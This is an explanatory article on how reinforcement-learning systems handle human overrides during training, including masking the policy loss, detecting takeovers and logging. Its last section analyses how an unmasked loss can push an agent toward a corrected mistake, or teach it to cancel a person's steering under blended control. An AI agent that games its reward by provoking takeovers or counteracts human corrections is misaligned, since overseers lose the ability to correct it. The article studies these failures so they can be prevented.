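# Human override during training and the masking of the policy loss

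## How a policy learns, and what changes when a person takes over

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. On a real machine, some of those trials would end in a crash, so engineers often have a person watch the agent during training and briefly take the controls when something goes wrong. A step on which the machine receives the person's action instead of the agent's is an override, also called an "intervention" or "takeover" in many papers. Many standard learning rules rely on the assumption that the agent chooses all its own actions, which an override violates. The usual fix is a mask, a factor that switches off part of the learning rule on the steps the person controlled.

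In 2025 and 2026 the main use of such training is robot manipulation, where a robot arm practises a task such as inserting a plug or folding a towel while an operator stands by with a hand controller. *Res-HIL* (2026), a paper on dexterous manipulation, traces the idea to *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to a drone flying between obstacles. Overrides can make up much of the data. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ran HIL-SERL, an established system of this kind, on five real tasks, and the human intervention rate averaged 54 per cent, ranging from 39 per cent for transferring a ring to 77 per cent for folding a towel.

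### State, action, reward and critic

Suppose a learning program is steering a car along a road. The car drifts towards a lorry standing half in the lane, and the person in the driver's seat turns the wheel left.

The state is the information the program has at one moment, here the camera picture, the speed and the position in the lane. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Practical Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a state has to contain enough information for a sensible choice. If it included the speed but not the lane position, the program would have no basis for steering. The action is the command sent to the steering wheel. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example has only two actions, "hold straight" and "steer left". After each action the car is in a new state and the program receives a reward, a number the designer defined in advance. Suppose the reward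 is 1 point for every step on the road and minus 25 for a collision, which ends the episode (one complete drive).

Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if the car holds straight, earns a point on each of two steps and hits the lorry on the third, its return is $1 + 0.9 - 0.81 \times 25$, or about −18.4. If it steers left, the road beyond stays clear and it earns a point on every step, its return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

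The policy, or actor, is the learned function that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. In practice it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters, usually written $\theta$. The probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Suppose our car's policy, in the state just before the lorry, holds straight with probability 0.8 and steers left with probability 0.2.

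A second network, called the critic or value function, learns to estimate the returns of −18.4 and 10 from recorded rewards, because the program isn't given them in advance. Some critics estimate the future reward that follows a state, written $V(s)$, and others estimate the future reward that follows taking an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$. A common way to train a critic is to shift its estimate for one state towards the sum of the reward received and the discounted estimate for the next state.

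The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Here the average is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-18.4)$, or about −12.7, so steering left has an advantage of about 22.7 and holding straight has an advantage of about −5.7. Both advantages depend on the current policy. If the policy already steered left nearly every time, its average would be much higher and steering left would have almost no advantage.

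### Raising the probability of what went well

Training needs a quantity to push down, and that quantity is the loss. Its gradient is the list of its derivatives, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in parameter space where the loss grows fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The policy loss is the loss that makes the policy earn more reward. In the policy-gradient family of algorithms it has, for a single step $t$, this form:

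$$L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) = -A_t \,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Minimising this loss makes an action more probable in a given state if it turned out better than the critic's estimate for that state, and less probable if it turned out worse. The logarithm is a convenient measure of how probable the policy made the action, and the minus sign is there because gradient descent minimises. The advantage is held fixed while the parameters change.

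Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, works out the gradient for a robot with two actions, walk and jump, whose probability of jumping comes from an adjustable score passed through an S-shaped curve. The same algebra applies to the car. If $p$ is the probability of steering left, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the score's constant term is $1 - p$ when the car steered left and $-p$ when it held straight. With a learning rate of 0.01, one left turn moves that term by $0.01 \times 22.7 \times 0.8$, which raises the probability of steering left in that state from 20 to about 23 per cent. One collision moves it by $0.01 \times (-5.7) \times (-0.2)$, which raises the probability from 20 to 20.2 per cent. Both updates make steering left more likely, but the one from the rare good action is much larger. An agent that almost never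 tries the left turn will therefore hit many lorries before it learns to steer left, which is a large part of the case for letting a person step in.

Nothing in the formula identifies who chose $a_t$. It contains a state, an action, a probability and a score.

### Copying the person

Imitation learning does without the reward. A person demonstrates, and training shrinks the difference between what the policy would do and what the person did in the same state. For an action that varies continuously, such as a steering angle, the usual imitation loss is the squared distance

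$$L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = \lVert \mu_\theta(s_t) - a_t^{h} \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_\theta(s_t)$ is the policy's own action and $a_t^{h}$ the person's. If the policy would keep the wheel at 0 degrees and the person turns it 15 degrees to the left, the loss is 225. Once training has brought the policy to 5 degrees, it is 100. For a choice among separate actions the standard loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t^{h} \mid s_t)$, which has the same form as the policy loss with the advantage fixed at 1. Imitation, in other words, treats every action of the person as equally worth repeating.

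That is a strong assumption. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained, and stepped in when they judged it was failing or making too little progress. Measured against a reference estimate of the best achievable return, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of the corrections. So the person's turn of the wheel is good but noisy evidence about what to do near a lorry.

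Plain imitation has another weakness, which overrides happen to address. A policy that has only seen a careful driver keep to the middle of the lane has no data on how to recover after drifting out. Small errors carry it into unfamiliar states, where its errors grow. Santana describes the classic remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner drives and an expert labels the states it reaches with the action it should have taken. An override yields similar data, since the person acts where the agent has got into trouble. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) places human takeovers on robots in this tradition.

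### Whose data a learning rule can use

The imitation loss needs the person's actions, while the policy loss in the form above needs data that the current policy itself produced. The exact gradient of the policy loss contains a sum over all possible actions, each weighted by the probability that the policy gives it. Nobody can try every action in every state, so the algorithm estimates the sum from one action that it draws from the policy. On average, these estimates equal the exact gradient. If the actions come from somewhere else, their frequencies no longer match the weights, and the average is the gradient of a different quantity.

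On-policy learning assumes that its data came from the current policy, while off-policy learning can use data from other sources, including older versions of the policy and people. According to *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022), on-policy algorithms typically store the current policy's steps in a rollout buffer and empty it after each update, whereas off-policy algorithms keep a replay buffer, which drops its oldest steps once it is full. The survey places Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a very common algorithm, somewhere in between because it makes several updates with each batch of data before discarding it.

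A replay buffer stores transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Training samples them at random, possibly long after they were recorded. Off-policy learning can use these old transitions because its critic usually estimates $Q(s,a)$, which takes the action as an input. If a car turns left at a given spot, the result is the same whether the policy or a person turned the wheel. In many of these algorithms, the policy loss also changes form. The critic evaluates the action the policy would now choose in the recorded state, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise that estimate. The policy loss therefore no longer depends directly on the recorded action or its probability, though the recorded action still shapes the critic.

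### The step the agent did not control

Back to the lorry. The policy has just picked "hold straight", and the person turns left. There are now two actions for one moment. The proposed action $a_t$ is the one the policy chose, whether or not anything came of it. The executed action is the one that reached the wheel. A marker, the override flag $g_t$, equals 1 on steps the person controlled and 0 on all others, so that

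$$a_t^{\text{exec}} = g_t\, a_t^{h} + (1 - g_t)\, a_t$$

On an autonomous step ($g_t = 0$), the proposed and executed actions are the same, so the formulas above apply as written. When $g_t = 1$, they usually differ. The gate is whatever decides the value of $g_t$. In the car it is the person's own judgement, while other systems use a rule or an estimate of risk. The mixed policy is the combination of person, gate and agent that generates the data. The intervention rate is the share of steps (or, in some papers, of episodes) in which the person took over.

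The flag corresponds to a physical control. Wang and colleagues' drone had a switch on the remote controller that let the expert's commands replace the policy's at any time. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which trains a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, the operator presses a foot pedal to switch between autonomous operation and teleoperation, and the software records the pedal's state with every transition.

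Systems differ in what else they record. Wang and colleagues store the state, the executed action, the reward and the flag, so the data doesn't include the policy's rejected proposal. Lin and colleagues store the usual transition in a general replay buffer at every step, and also in a separate demonstration buffer when a person or an automated helper is in control. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, train a small policy that refines the suggestions of a large robot model whose parameters stay fixed, and they store the model's suggestion alongside the human correction. An earlier system, RL Token, replaced the suggestion with the correction, so on those steps its policy was trained with human actions as an input, even though that input would contain only the model's suggestions once no person was there to intervene.

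A complete record of the overridden step might then contain the state "lorry ahead", the proposal "hold straight", the executed action "steer left", a reward of 1, the next state "clear road", and $g_t = 1$. The record is accurate, but the good outcome came from the left turn, which the policy did not choose. Wang and colleagues explain that the policy gradient calculation needs data from the policy itself, and that the ordinary loss no longer applies as it stands once an expert intervenes. Their approximate solution is to multiply the policy loss by $1 - g_t$, which leaves the loss unchanged on autonomous steps and sets it to zero on overridden steps.

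Discarding the whole record would waste useful data, particularly at the intervention rates that Lin and colleagues measured. The critic could still learn from it what happens to a car that swerves here, although a critic that learns only the value of states will then estimate how well the car does with a person ready to grab the wheel. The imitation loss could use the person's action as its target. The designer therefore has to decide separately for each part of the learning rule whether it may use data from steps the agent did not control and, if so, which of the two actions it should use.

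## How control passes between person and agent

All of those choices depend on how the system sets the override flag $g_t$. At each step, the software has to detect whether a person is taking over, choose which action to execute, record what happened and decide when to hand control back. A driving simulator at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore is a useful example because its designers published their exact rules.

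### Detecting a takeover at the steering wheel

In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), people supervised a simulated car while it learned to change lanes and overtake on a two-lane road. They sat at a steering wheel in front of three screens and could turn the wheel whenever they thought the car needed help. The only action was the steering angle, which the software rescaled to run from 0 (135 degrees left) to 1 (135 degrees right), with 0.5 for straight ahead. The executed action follows the same formula as in the lorry example, $a_t^{\text{exec}} = g_t\, a_t^{h} + (1 - g_t)\, a_t$. This is a hard switch, so the person's command either replaces the agent's completely or has no effect. The agent's command $a_t$ is the policy's output plus a little random noise, which makes the car try slightly different angles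 as it learns.

The simulator has no button for taking over, so the software infers $g_t$ from the movement of the wheel. A takeover begins when the steering rate exceeds 0.02 and ends once the rate has stayed below 0.01 for 0.2 seconds. The lower threshold and the delay stop $g_t$ from flickering when a driver turns the wheel unevenly. The journal version, *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), keeps the same numbers. Both versions also describe the trigger as a steering angle of more than five degrees. This is probably the same rule, a change of about five degrees between readings, because the rescaled range covers 270 degrees and 0.02 therefore corresponds to 5.4 degrees.

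A driver who keeps the wheel in one position loses control under this rule. Suppose the software reads the wheel every 0.1 seconds and the agent would steer straight ahead. The driver turns the wheel 15 degrees left to get round a lorry and holds it there.

| Time (s) | Driver's wheel | Agent's proposal | Flag $g$ | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | straight | straight | 0 | straight |
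| 0.1 | 8° left | straight | 1 | 8° left |
| 0.2 | 15° left | straight | 1 | 15° left |
| 0.3 | 15° left | straight | 1 | 15° left |
| 0.4 | 15° left | straight | 0 | straight |

At 0.4 seconds the wheel has not moved for 0.2 seconds, so control returns to the agent and the car heads for the lorry again, although the driver is still steering left. To regain control, the driver has to jerk the wheel by about another five degrees. A driver who wants to stop the agent from swerving by keeping the wheel straight cannot take over at all, because a takeover starts only when the wheel moves.

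The printed formula is stricter than the description in words. It sets the flag to 1 only while the rate is above 0.02, so control would return to the agent as soon as the turn slowed down. It also uses the signed rate, and a left turn lowers the rescaled number, so only right turns could start a takeover. The software presumably used the size of the change and kept the flag at 1 until the wheel came to rest.

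A separate switch, like the one on the drone's remote controller or the foot pedal for the robot hand, avoids the problem because the person can hold still while staying in control, but it adds a movement to make in an emergency. A hand controller that commands speed can have the same problem as the steering wheel. If the software detects an override by checking whether the stick is deflected, an operator who wants to keep the arm still gives the same reading as one who has let go.

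### Watching all the time or some of the time

A person who can take over at any moment normally has to watch constantly, and Wu and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. Ten licensed drivers supervised training in two modes. In the continuous mode, they watched every episode. In the intermittent mode, they could step in during only 30 of every 100 episodes, and the screens went dark for the rest.

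The drivers controlled 25.0 per cent of all steps in the continuous mode and 14.9 per cent in the intermittent mode, where they could watch only some of the episodes. If the episodes were about equally long, the drivers controlled roughly half of the steps in the episodes they could watch, about twice the share in the continuous mode.

The reward rose earlier with continuous supervision, but both modes ended at about the same level. During training without human guidance, the average reward was −0.26 in the continuous mode and −0.42 in the intermittent. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), but with only ten drivers, that is weak evidence that the two modes are equally good. The drivers also had an extra half hour of practice before the continuous runs, which may have helped that mode. The intermittent mode's clear advantage was its workload, which the drivers rated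 lower in a questionnaire.

Under continuous supervision, an override flag of 0 suggests that the person saw nothing worth correcting, but under intermittent supervision it may only mean that nobody was watching. The policy loss mask works the same way in both cases, since the agent chose the action. However, a method that treats the absence of an override as approval would also count unwatched actions as approved, unless the log shows when someone was watching.

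### When people step in, and how well they do it

In Wu and colleagues' simulator, the person alone decides when to take over. Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger (2019), a variant of the DAgger algorithm, applies the same principle to imitation learning. In Lin and colleagues' summary, the expert controls the switch between policy and human. The expert takes over when the policy is close to failing, and the program adds the expert's corrections to the data that the policy imitates.

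*Q-OIL* tested whether people take over in response to bad actions. It found that, compared with a reference policy's actions, the robot's were about as good when people took over as when they did not. The data came from eight supervisors, whose 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and a reference critic and used them to judge every moment of the recordings.

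Recent progress did differ. Progress over the last $k$ steps is $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, where $V^*(s_t)$ is the reference critic's estimate for the current state. People tended to step in when this difference was close to zero or negative, meaning the estimated value had levelled off or dropped. For example, a supervisor waits when a robot misses a plug socket once, because the robot may correct itself, but takes over if it is still scraping around the socket several seconds later.

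The researchers turned this into a simple model of the human gate. If progress over the last $k$ steps falls below a minimum $\delta$, the simulated supervisor takes over with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise, it takes over with a lower probability $\beta$. The model uses probabilities because people don't react the same way every time. The researchers then used simulated supervisors that follow this rule to rank six learning algorithms. The ranking matched the one from real people exactly, while simulated supervisors that reacted to single bad actions produced a ranking that matched less well. However, the researchers compared only six algorithms and had tuned $k$ and $\delta$ on human data.

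If operators wait for progress to stall before stepping in, the flag switches on late. When a robot scrapes around the socket for five seconds before the operator steps in, those five seconds have $g = 0$ and correctly stay in the policy loss, because the policy chose those actions.

The corrections vary in quality, as the comparison with the robot's own actions suggested. *Q-OIL* adds that people and fully trained policies often use different solutions. In the states where people had intervened, the reference critic rated the final policy's action at least as highly as the person's, yet both the people and the policy succeeded in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. *Q-OIL* attributes this to many tasks having several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. An operator can't see which one the policy is heading for and may push it towards the other.

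Practice seems to matter too, at least while the person is in control. When Wu and colleagues recruited ten new participants who had not practised on the simulator, the average reward during human guidance was −0.46, compared with −0.03 for the practised drivers. Over all of training, the averages were −0.48 and −0.21, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Wu and colleagues conclude that their method requires no specific level of skill. With groups this small, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect of practice.

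### Letting software decide

Constant watching takes up a person's time, so other systems let software decide when control passes between person and robot. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2022, bases the decision on novelty and risk, according to Lin and colleagues. Novelty is high when a state looks unlike the training data, and risk is high when the task is likely to fail from there. The person can do other work until the robot calls, and the designer can limit how often it does so.

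But a robot can be in a familiar and perfectly safe state and still get nowhere. Deng, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that such unproductive attempts account for most of the human effort in this kind of training. Their trigger therefore measures lack of progress, much as Q-OIL's supervisors seem to do. A network estimates a value $V_t$ that runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion, and the system computes a risk score from its recent changes:

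$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\bigr]$$

$\epsilon$ is the progress that a healthy attempt should make on each step. The bracket is the shortfall on one step, and the factor $\gamma_r$, between 0 and 1, gives older steps less weight. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the window covers five steps and we ignore the weighting. If the value has stayed at 0.3, the shortfalls add up to 0.1 and the score is $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$. If the value has risen by 0.02 on each step, the score is 0. A second network is trained to predict this score, and the software takes over when its prediction exceeds a fixed threshold.

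The factor $1 - V_t$ lowers the score near the end of a task. If the value is stuck at 0.9, the same shortfalls give a score of only 0.01. This prevents needless takeovers when the robot has almost finished, but it could delay help when a plug jams just short of its final position.

After the software takes over, it needs a way to recover from the failure. UniIntervene searches a memory of past interventions for a similar-looking failure, retrieves a good state that the robot reached later in that attempt, and uses a separate policy to steer towards it. In one test of inserting a computer memory module, the trigger fired at step 13 of 42, after the estimated value had been flat for a while, and the robot then completed the insertion. Deng and colleagues point out that the takeover comes too early or too late if the value estimate doesn't reflect real progress. The memory is also less useful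 for failures that it doesn't contain.

UniIntervene++, from an overlapping group of researchers, goes further and learns the gate while the robot trains. At each decision point, its intervention agent chooses one of three controllers: the policy in training, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or CodePolicy, which runs a plan made of basic movements such as opening the gripper or moving to an object. The intervention agent receives the task reward minus penalties for using help and for taking long, which favours choosing the policy once it is good enough. A person can still override everything in an emergency.

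Both groups compared their systems with HIL-SERL, in which a person does all the correcting. Each group used five real tasks, three of which were the same or nearly the same in both tests.

| Test by | System | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81% |
| Deng and colleagues | UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% |
| Lin and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
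| Lin and colleagues | UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

UniIntervene saved human work in both tests, but its success rate was higher in only one. Deng and colleagues report an improvement of 8.6 per cent relative to HIL-SERL's score, which amounts to seven more successes in 100 attempts. When Lin and colleagues ran the two systems again, the success rates were equal.

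Under UniIntervene++, a person controlled only 0.77 per cent of the steps, but a person and an automated helper together controlled 56.04 per cent, slightly more than HIL-SERL's 54.03 per cent. The policy in training had about as much help as under HIL-SERL, but most of it came from software. Some of the human work may have moved into preparing the task plan for CodePolicy. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy on two tasks, success fell to zero on both.

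It makes no difference to the policy loss whether a person or a program replaced the policy's action, because the policy didn't choose the replacement in either case. If a log in such a system marked only human control, it would wrongly show more than half of all steps as the policy's own. UniIntervene++ avoids this by storing the source of every action.

### Handing control back

Returning control too early puts the robot back in the situation it couldn't handle, and returning it too late gives the policy less practice. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, the agent regains control once the steering wheel has been still for 0.2 seconds, regardless of what is happening on the road. A human supervisor with a pedal can wait until the danger has passed, but has to judge what the policy can currently handle, which changes as it learns.

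When the gate is an automated intervention agent, it may learn early in training that CodePolicy works and the policy does not, and so keep choosing CodePolicy. The policy then gets few chances to act, and the intervention agent never learns that the policy has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve regular test periods in which the policy must act without help. The robot passes a test if it completes the task, or if it makes enough progress along the path of a successful demonstration without straying too far from it. The test periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the robot strays or a safety stop ends the test.

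In one task, moving a ring from one place to another, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, and its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88 per cent. Choosing among the three controllers at random with fixed probabilities, while keeping the unassisted stretches, gave a final success rate of 75 per cent. So learning when to hand over seems to have helped, although Lin and colleagues did not test how much the unassisted stretches contributed on their own.

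### When the person and the robot are out of position

A driver can take over a steering wheel quickly because there is only one angle to match. A humanoid robot with jointed fingers is much harder to take over, because the operator's body and the robot's are in different positions at the moment of the switch. If the robot is holding a slice of bread and the operator's hand is open, an abrupt switch to the operator's control makes the robot open its hand.

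*ROVE* (2026), a system from XPENG Robotics, divides the takeover between two people. A supervisor who expects a failure pauses the robot. An operator with a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then copies the robot's posture as closely as possible, and the supervisor switches control to the operator. A filter smooths the first commands so that the joints don't jump. The operator continues until the task is complete, so control doesn't return to the policy within the same attempt.

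Even with these precautions, skilled operators often began by hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position. *ROVE* calls this period the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows. It also cites *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which found that a mismatch at takeover can make a robot's hand jump and can harm the robot's performance after the intervention.

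ROVE's comparison with HG-DAgger suggests that ignoring the difference during training can make a policy worse. The version of HG-DAgger it tested imitated everything the operator did after a takeover. On both test tasks, putting bread in a toaster and erasing a whiteboard, the resulting policy did worse than one trained only on ordinary demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly.

In another test the team moved a penalty that marks the failure in the training data from the end of the adaptation stage to the moment of takeover, and kept everything else the same. The robot's success rate at erasing marks fell from 65 to 50 per cent. With 20 attempts per setting, the gap is only three attempts, but it points the same way as the HG-DAgger result. A flag that switches to 1 at the takeover correctly records who is in control, but it doesn't show when the person's actions become worth learning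 from.

### Blended control

Another way to soften the switch is to combine the two commands. In blended control, the executed action is a weighted average of what the person and the agent want:

$$a_t^{\text{exec}} = w_t\, a_t^{h} + (1 - w_t)\, a_t, \qquad 0 \le w_t \le 1$$

The hard switch is the special case in which $w_t$ is always 0 or 1. Intermediate values let the weight rise gradually during a takeover and fall gradually afterwards, so the command doesn't jump. They also let the person adjust the agent's action without taking full control. Wu and colleagues mention something similar in one of their comparisons, a DAgger system in which participants had only "partial control authority" when they intervened.

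Blending can fail when there are two good solutions. Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, and the driver steers 15 degrees left to avoid it while the agent steers 15 degrees right. With $w_t = 0.5$, the average is straight ahead, into the obstacle. Blending also weakens a turn that only one of them makes. If the agent steers straight, the driver has to turn the wheel 30 degrees to get 15.

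Blended control is easy to confuse with the mixed policy, partly because the formulas look alike. *Q-OIL* writes the mixed policy as a weighted average of two probability distributions, with the gate's probability of an intervention as the weight. If that probability is 0.5 and the person steers left while the agent steers right, the car goes left half the time and right half the time. Each executed action comes from either the person or the agent. Under blended control with a weight between 0 and 1, the executed action is usually neither the person's nor the agent's, so a flag of 0 or 1 can't describe it, and the log has to contain the weight and both original commands. Even ROVE's filter creates a few such steps, because the smoothed command can differ from the operator's.

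### What to record at each step

The mask $1 - g_t$ uses only the flag, but errors in the flag are hard to detect or fix if the log contains nothing else. A useful log records at least the proposed action, the executed action, the flag and the time, in addition to the usual state, reward and next state.

Many systems record less. Wu and colleagues' system and the drone system, for example, store the executed action and the flag but not the agent's proposal. The proposal is hard to reconstruct later because it included random noise and the policy's parameters have since changed. Algorithms that compare the current policy with the one that collected the data also need the probability that the earlier policy gave to its proposed action, even when the person did something else. If the log contains both actions, an engineer can check that they are identical wherever $g_t = 0$, as they should be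 under a hard switch.

Each executed action needs its own flag, because many recent robot policies plan a block of actions at once. If a policy plans 16 movements and the operator steps in at the tenth, only the first nine executed movements are the policy's, so one flag for the whole block will be wrong for some of them. Where software can also take over, the log needs to record which controller chose each action, and when $g_t$ is used as a mask, it should be 1 for every controller other than the policy.

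The log needs timestamps to match the flag to the right action, because cameras, hand controllers and robot joints may all report at different rates. If the flag arrives 0.2 seconds late in a system that acts ten times a second, the log attributes the person's first two actions to the agent. ROVE also removes the pause between the robot's last action and the operator's first, so two neighbouring entries may have been recorded many seconds apart. Without the original times, nobody could tell from the log that the robot had stood still while the operator got into position.

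## How an unmasked loss trains the agent against the correction

The policy loss uses only one action per step, so when a log contains both the proposed and the executed action, the designer must choose between them. Without a mask, either choice can train the policy towards the mistake that the person corrected. If the system blends the person's command with the agent's, the agent can even learn to steer against the person. The worked examples below show these three cases, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

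### One overridden step

A car is heading for an obstacle. Its policy steers left, into the obstacle, with probability 0.8 and right, past it, with probability 0.2. The policy picks left, but a person forces the wheel to the right. The car stays on the road and earns a reward of 1. Some systems also subtract a penalty for every override. With a penalty of 5, as in Wang and colleagues' drone simulation, the total is −4.

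The policy here is a softmax, which keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{z_R}}{e^{z_L} + e^{z_R}}$$

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to a gap of $\ln 4$, or about 1.386, between the two scores. The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. The baseline, the critic's estimate for the state, is 0, so the advantage equals the reward. If the policy loss assigns advantage $A$ to action $a$, one update changes the score of $a$ by $\eta A\,(1 - \pi(a))$ and the other score by the same amount in the opposite direction.

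| Action credited | Override penalty | Advantage | Probability of right after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (executed) | 5 | −4 | 11.6% |
| Right (executed) | none | +1 | 22.7% |
| Left (proposed) | none | +1 | 19.4% |
| Left (proposed) | 5 | −4 | 22.7% |
| Neither (masked) | either | not used | 20.0% |

### Route one: crediting the executed action

Suppose the training program reads the executed action from the log and treats it as the policy's own. With the penalty, the score for right falls by $0.1 \times 4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ and the score for left rises by the same amount. The gap grows to 2.026, and the probability of steering right drops from 20 to 11.6 per cent. The designer meant the penalty for the left turn, but the loss applied it to the right turn and so made the correct action, which the person had demonstrated, less likely.

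A lower probability of right makes the next override more likely. Two more overrides of the same kind reduce that probability to 6.1 and then 3.0 per cent. The policy sometimes picks right by itself, which earns +1 without a penalty and makes right more probable. With these numbers, though, the average update lowers the probability of right whenever it is below 80 per cent.

When the advantage is positive, as in this example without the penalty, the same mistake raises the probability of right to 22.7 per cent and works like a weak form of imitation. The sign of the advantage therefore determines whether the policy moves towards the correction or away from it, and that sign depends on the critic as well as the reward. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary reward was 7 per step at the ideal speed, so a step with the penalty could still score +2. The advantage would still be negative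 if the critic had predicted 6.

An accurate critic removes part of the problem. In the example, the true average for the state is $0.8 \times (-4) + 0.2 \times 1 = -3$. With −3 as the baseline, the overridden step has an advantage of −1 and the policy's own right turn has an advantage of +4. Weighted by how often they occur, these two updates cancel, so the policy is no longer pushed away from right on average. Each override still lowers the probability of turning right, the first one to 17.6 per cent, and the policy still doesn't learn to avoid left. A critic is also unlikely to be this accurate early in training, when the policy tends to need the most help.

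A critic that estimates $Q(s,a)$ should still learn from the executed action, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends for systems in which a safety module replaces the agent's action.

Some experimental evidence bears on this choice, though with software in the person's place. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a simulated quadrotor to hold its position while a program replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. Crediting the executed action reduced average performance across five algorithms with ten runs each. Crediting it seemed to help when the program instead moved an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. The test attached no penalty to the executed action, and a random safe action is a poor stand-in for a skilled correction. The results support the claim that the choice of action matters, but they don't reproduce the drop from 20 to 11.6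 per cent.

### Route two: crediting the proposed action

The training program could instead credit left, the action the policy sampled, but the reward of 1 came from the person's right turn. Crediting left with that reward raises its score by $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, and the probability of right falls to 19.4 per cent. If the car had hit the obstacle and received the −25 from the lorry example, one update would have raised the probability of right to about 40 per cent. By preventing the crash, the override also removed the strongest evidence against turning left.

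A fall of 0.6 percentage points is small, and the average change is zero. When the policy picks right unaided, it also earns a reward of 1, and that update is four times as large but happens a quarter as often, so the two cancel exactly.

This result is correct for what the estimator measures, which is the reward the car earns with the supervisor present. While the supervisor is ready to take the wheel, both proposals end in a right turn and a reward of 1, so neither is better. The policy needs no correction if the supervisor will always be there, but if the car will later drive alone, left leads to a collision, and training has optimized the wrong objective.

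The average update can also favour the mistake. Suppose the agent's right turn is clumsy and earns only 0.5, while the person's earns 1. Proposing left then earns more than proposing right, because it makes the person take over, so the average update lowers the probability of right. This effect grows with the supervisor's advantage in skill over the agent.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes the same consequence for a shield, a program that checks each action against formal safety rules and replaces it if it breaks them. If the unsafe proposal receives the reward of the safe replacement, unsafe proposals can be part of the optimal policy, and the agent never has to learn to avoid them. This is acceptable in the paper's setting because the shield stays in place after training, but a person who supervises a robot for an afternoon won't be there to correct it later.

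Subtracting the override penalty from the proposal's reward reverses the direction of the update. Left then has an advantage of −4, and the probability of right rises to 22.7 per cent. The same penalty cut that probability to 11.6 per cent when the loss attached it to the executed action. In the quadrotor test, crediting the proposal and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest replaced actions of the four methods compared. It also beat the average of the algorithms that trained without any protection. Penalties have side effects, since they also change the agent's behaviour long before an override.

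### Route three: cancelling the person's input under blended control

Under blended control, the agent's command still has some effect while the person is steering, so the agent can use it to counteract the person's command.

Let steering commands run from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and let the executed action be half the person's command and half the agent's. The person steers 0.8. The critic gives its highest estimate to a steering command of 0.2. If training adjusts the agent's command so that the command reaching the wheel gets the highest estimate, the best response satisfies

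$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5\,a = 0.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = -0.4$$

The agent steers left while the person steers right, and the car follows the critic's preference. For a general weight $w$ on the person's command $h$, and a preferred command $c$, the solution is

$$a^{*} = \frac{c - w h}{1 - w}$$

With equal weights, the agent lowers its steering output by 0.1 for every 0.1 the person adds. If the person turns the wheel fully to the right, to 1.0, the agent responds with −0.6 and the car still steers 0.2, so the wheel would seem to the driver to have no effect. The calculation treats the person's input as another force acting on the car, and the agent would compensate for a steady crosswind in the same way.

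The agent cancels the person's correction completely only if two conditions hold. First, the critic must rate some other steering value above the person's 0.8. If it also rated 0.8 highest, the agent would learn to command 0.8 too. The critic's value may be the better one, in which case the agent is compensating for the person's mistake. Second, the training signal must reach the agent's command through the blend. If the critic instead evaluates the agent's command as though it were the only one, the best command is 0.2, and the car steers 0.5, halfway between the agent's command and the person's.

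To cancel the person's input, the agent also has to observe or predict it. Suppose the person steers 0.8 half the time and −0.4 half the time, in states that look identical to the agent. If the critic's estimate falls with the squared distance from 0.2, the agent can offset only the average input, which is 0.2, so its best command is also 0.2. When the person steers 0.8, the car then steers 0.5. The agent can more easily cancel the input of a person who reacts the same way at every obstacle, even if it can't read the steering wheel directly.

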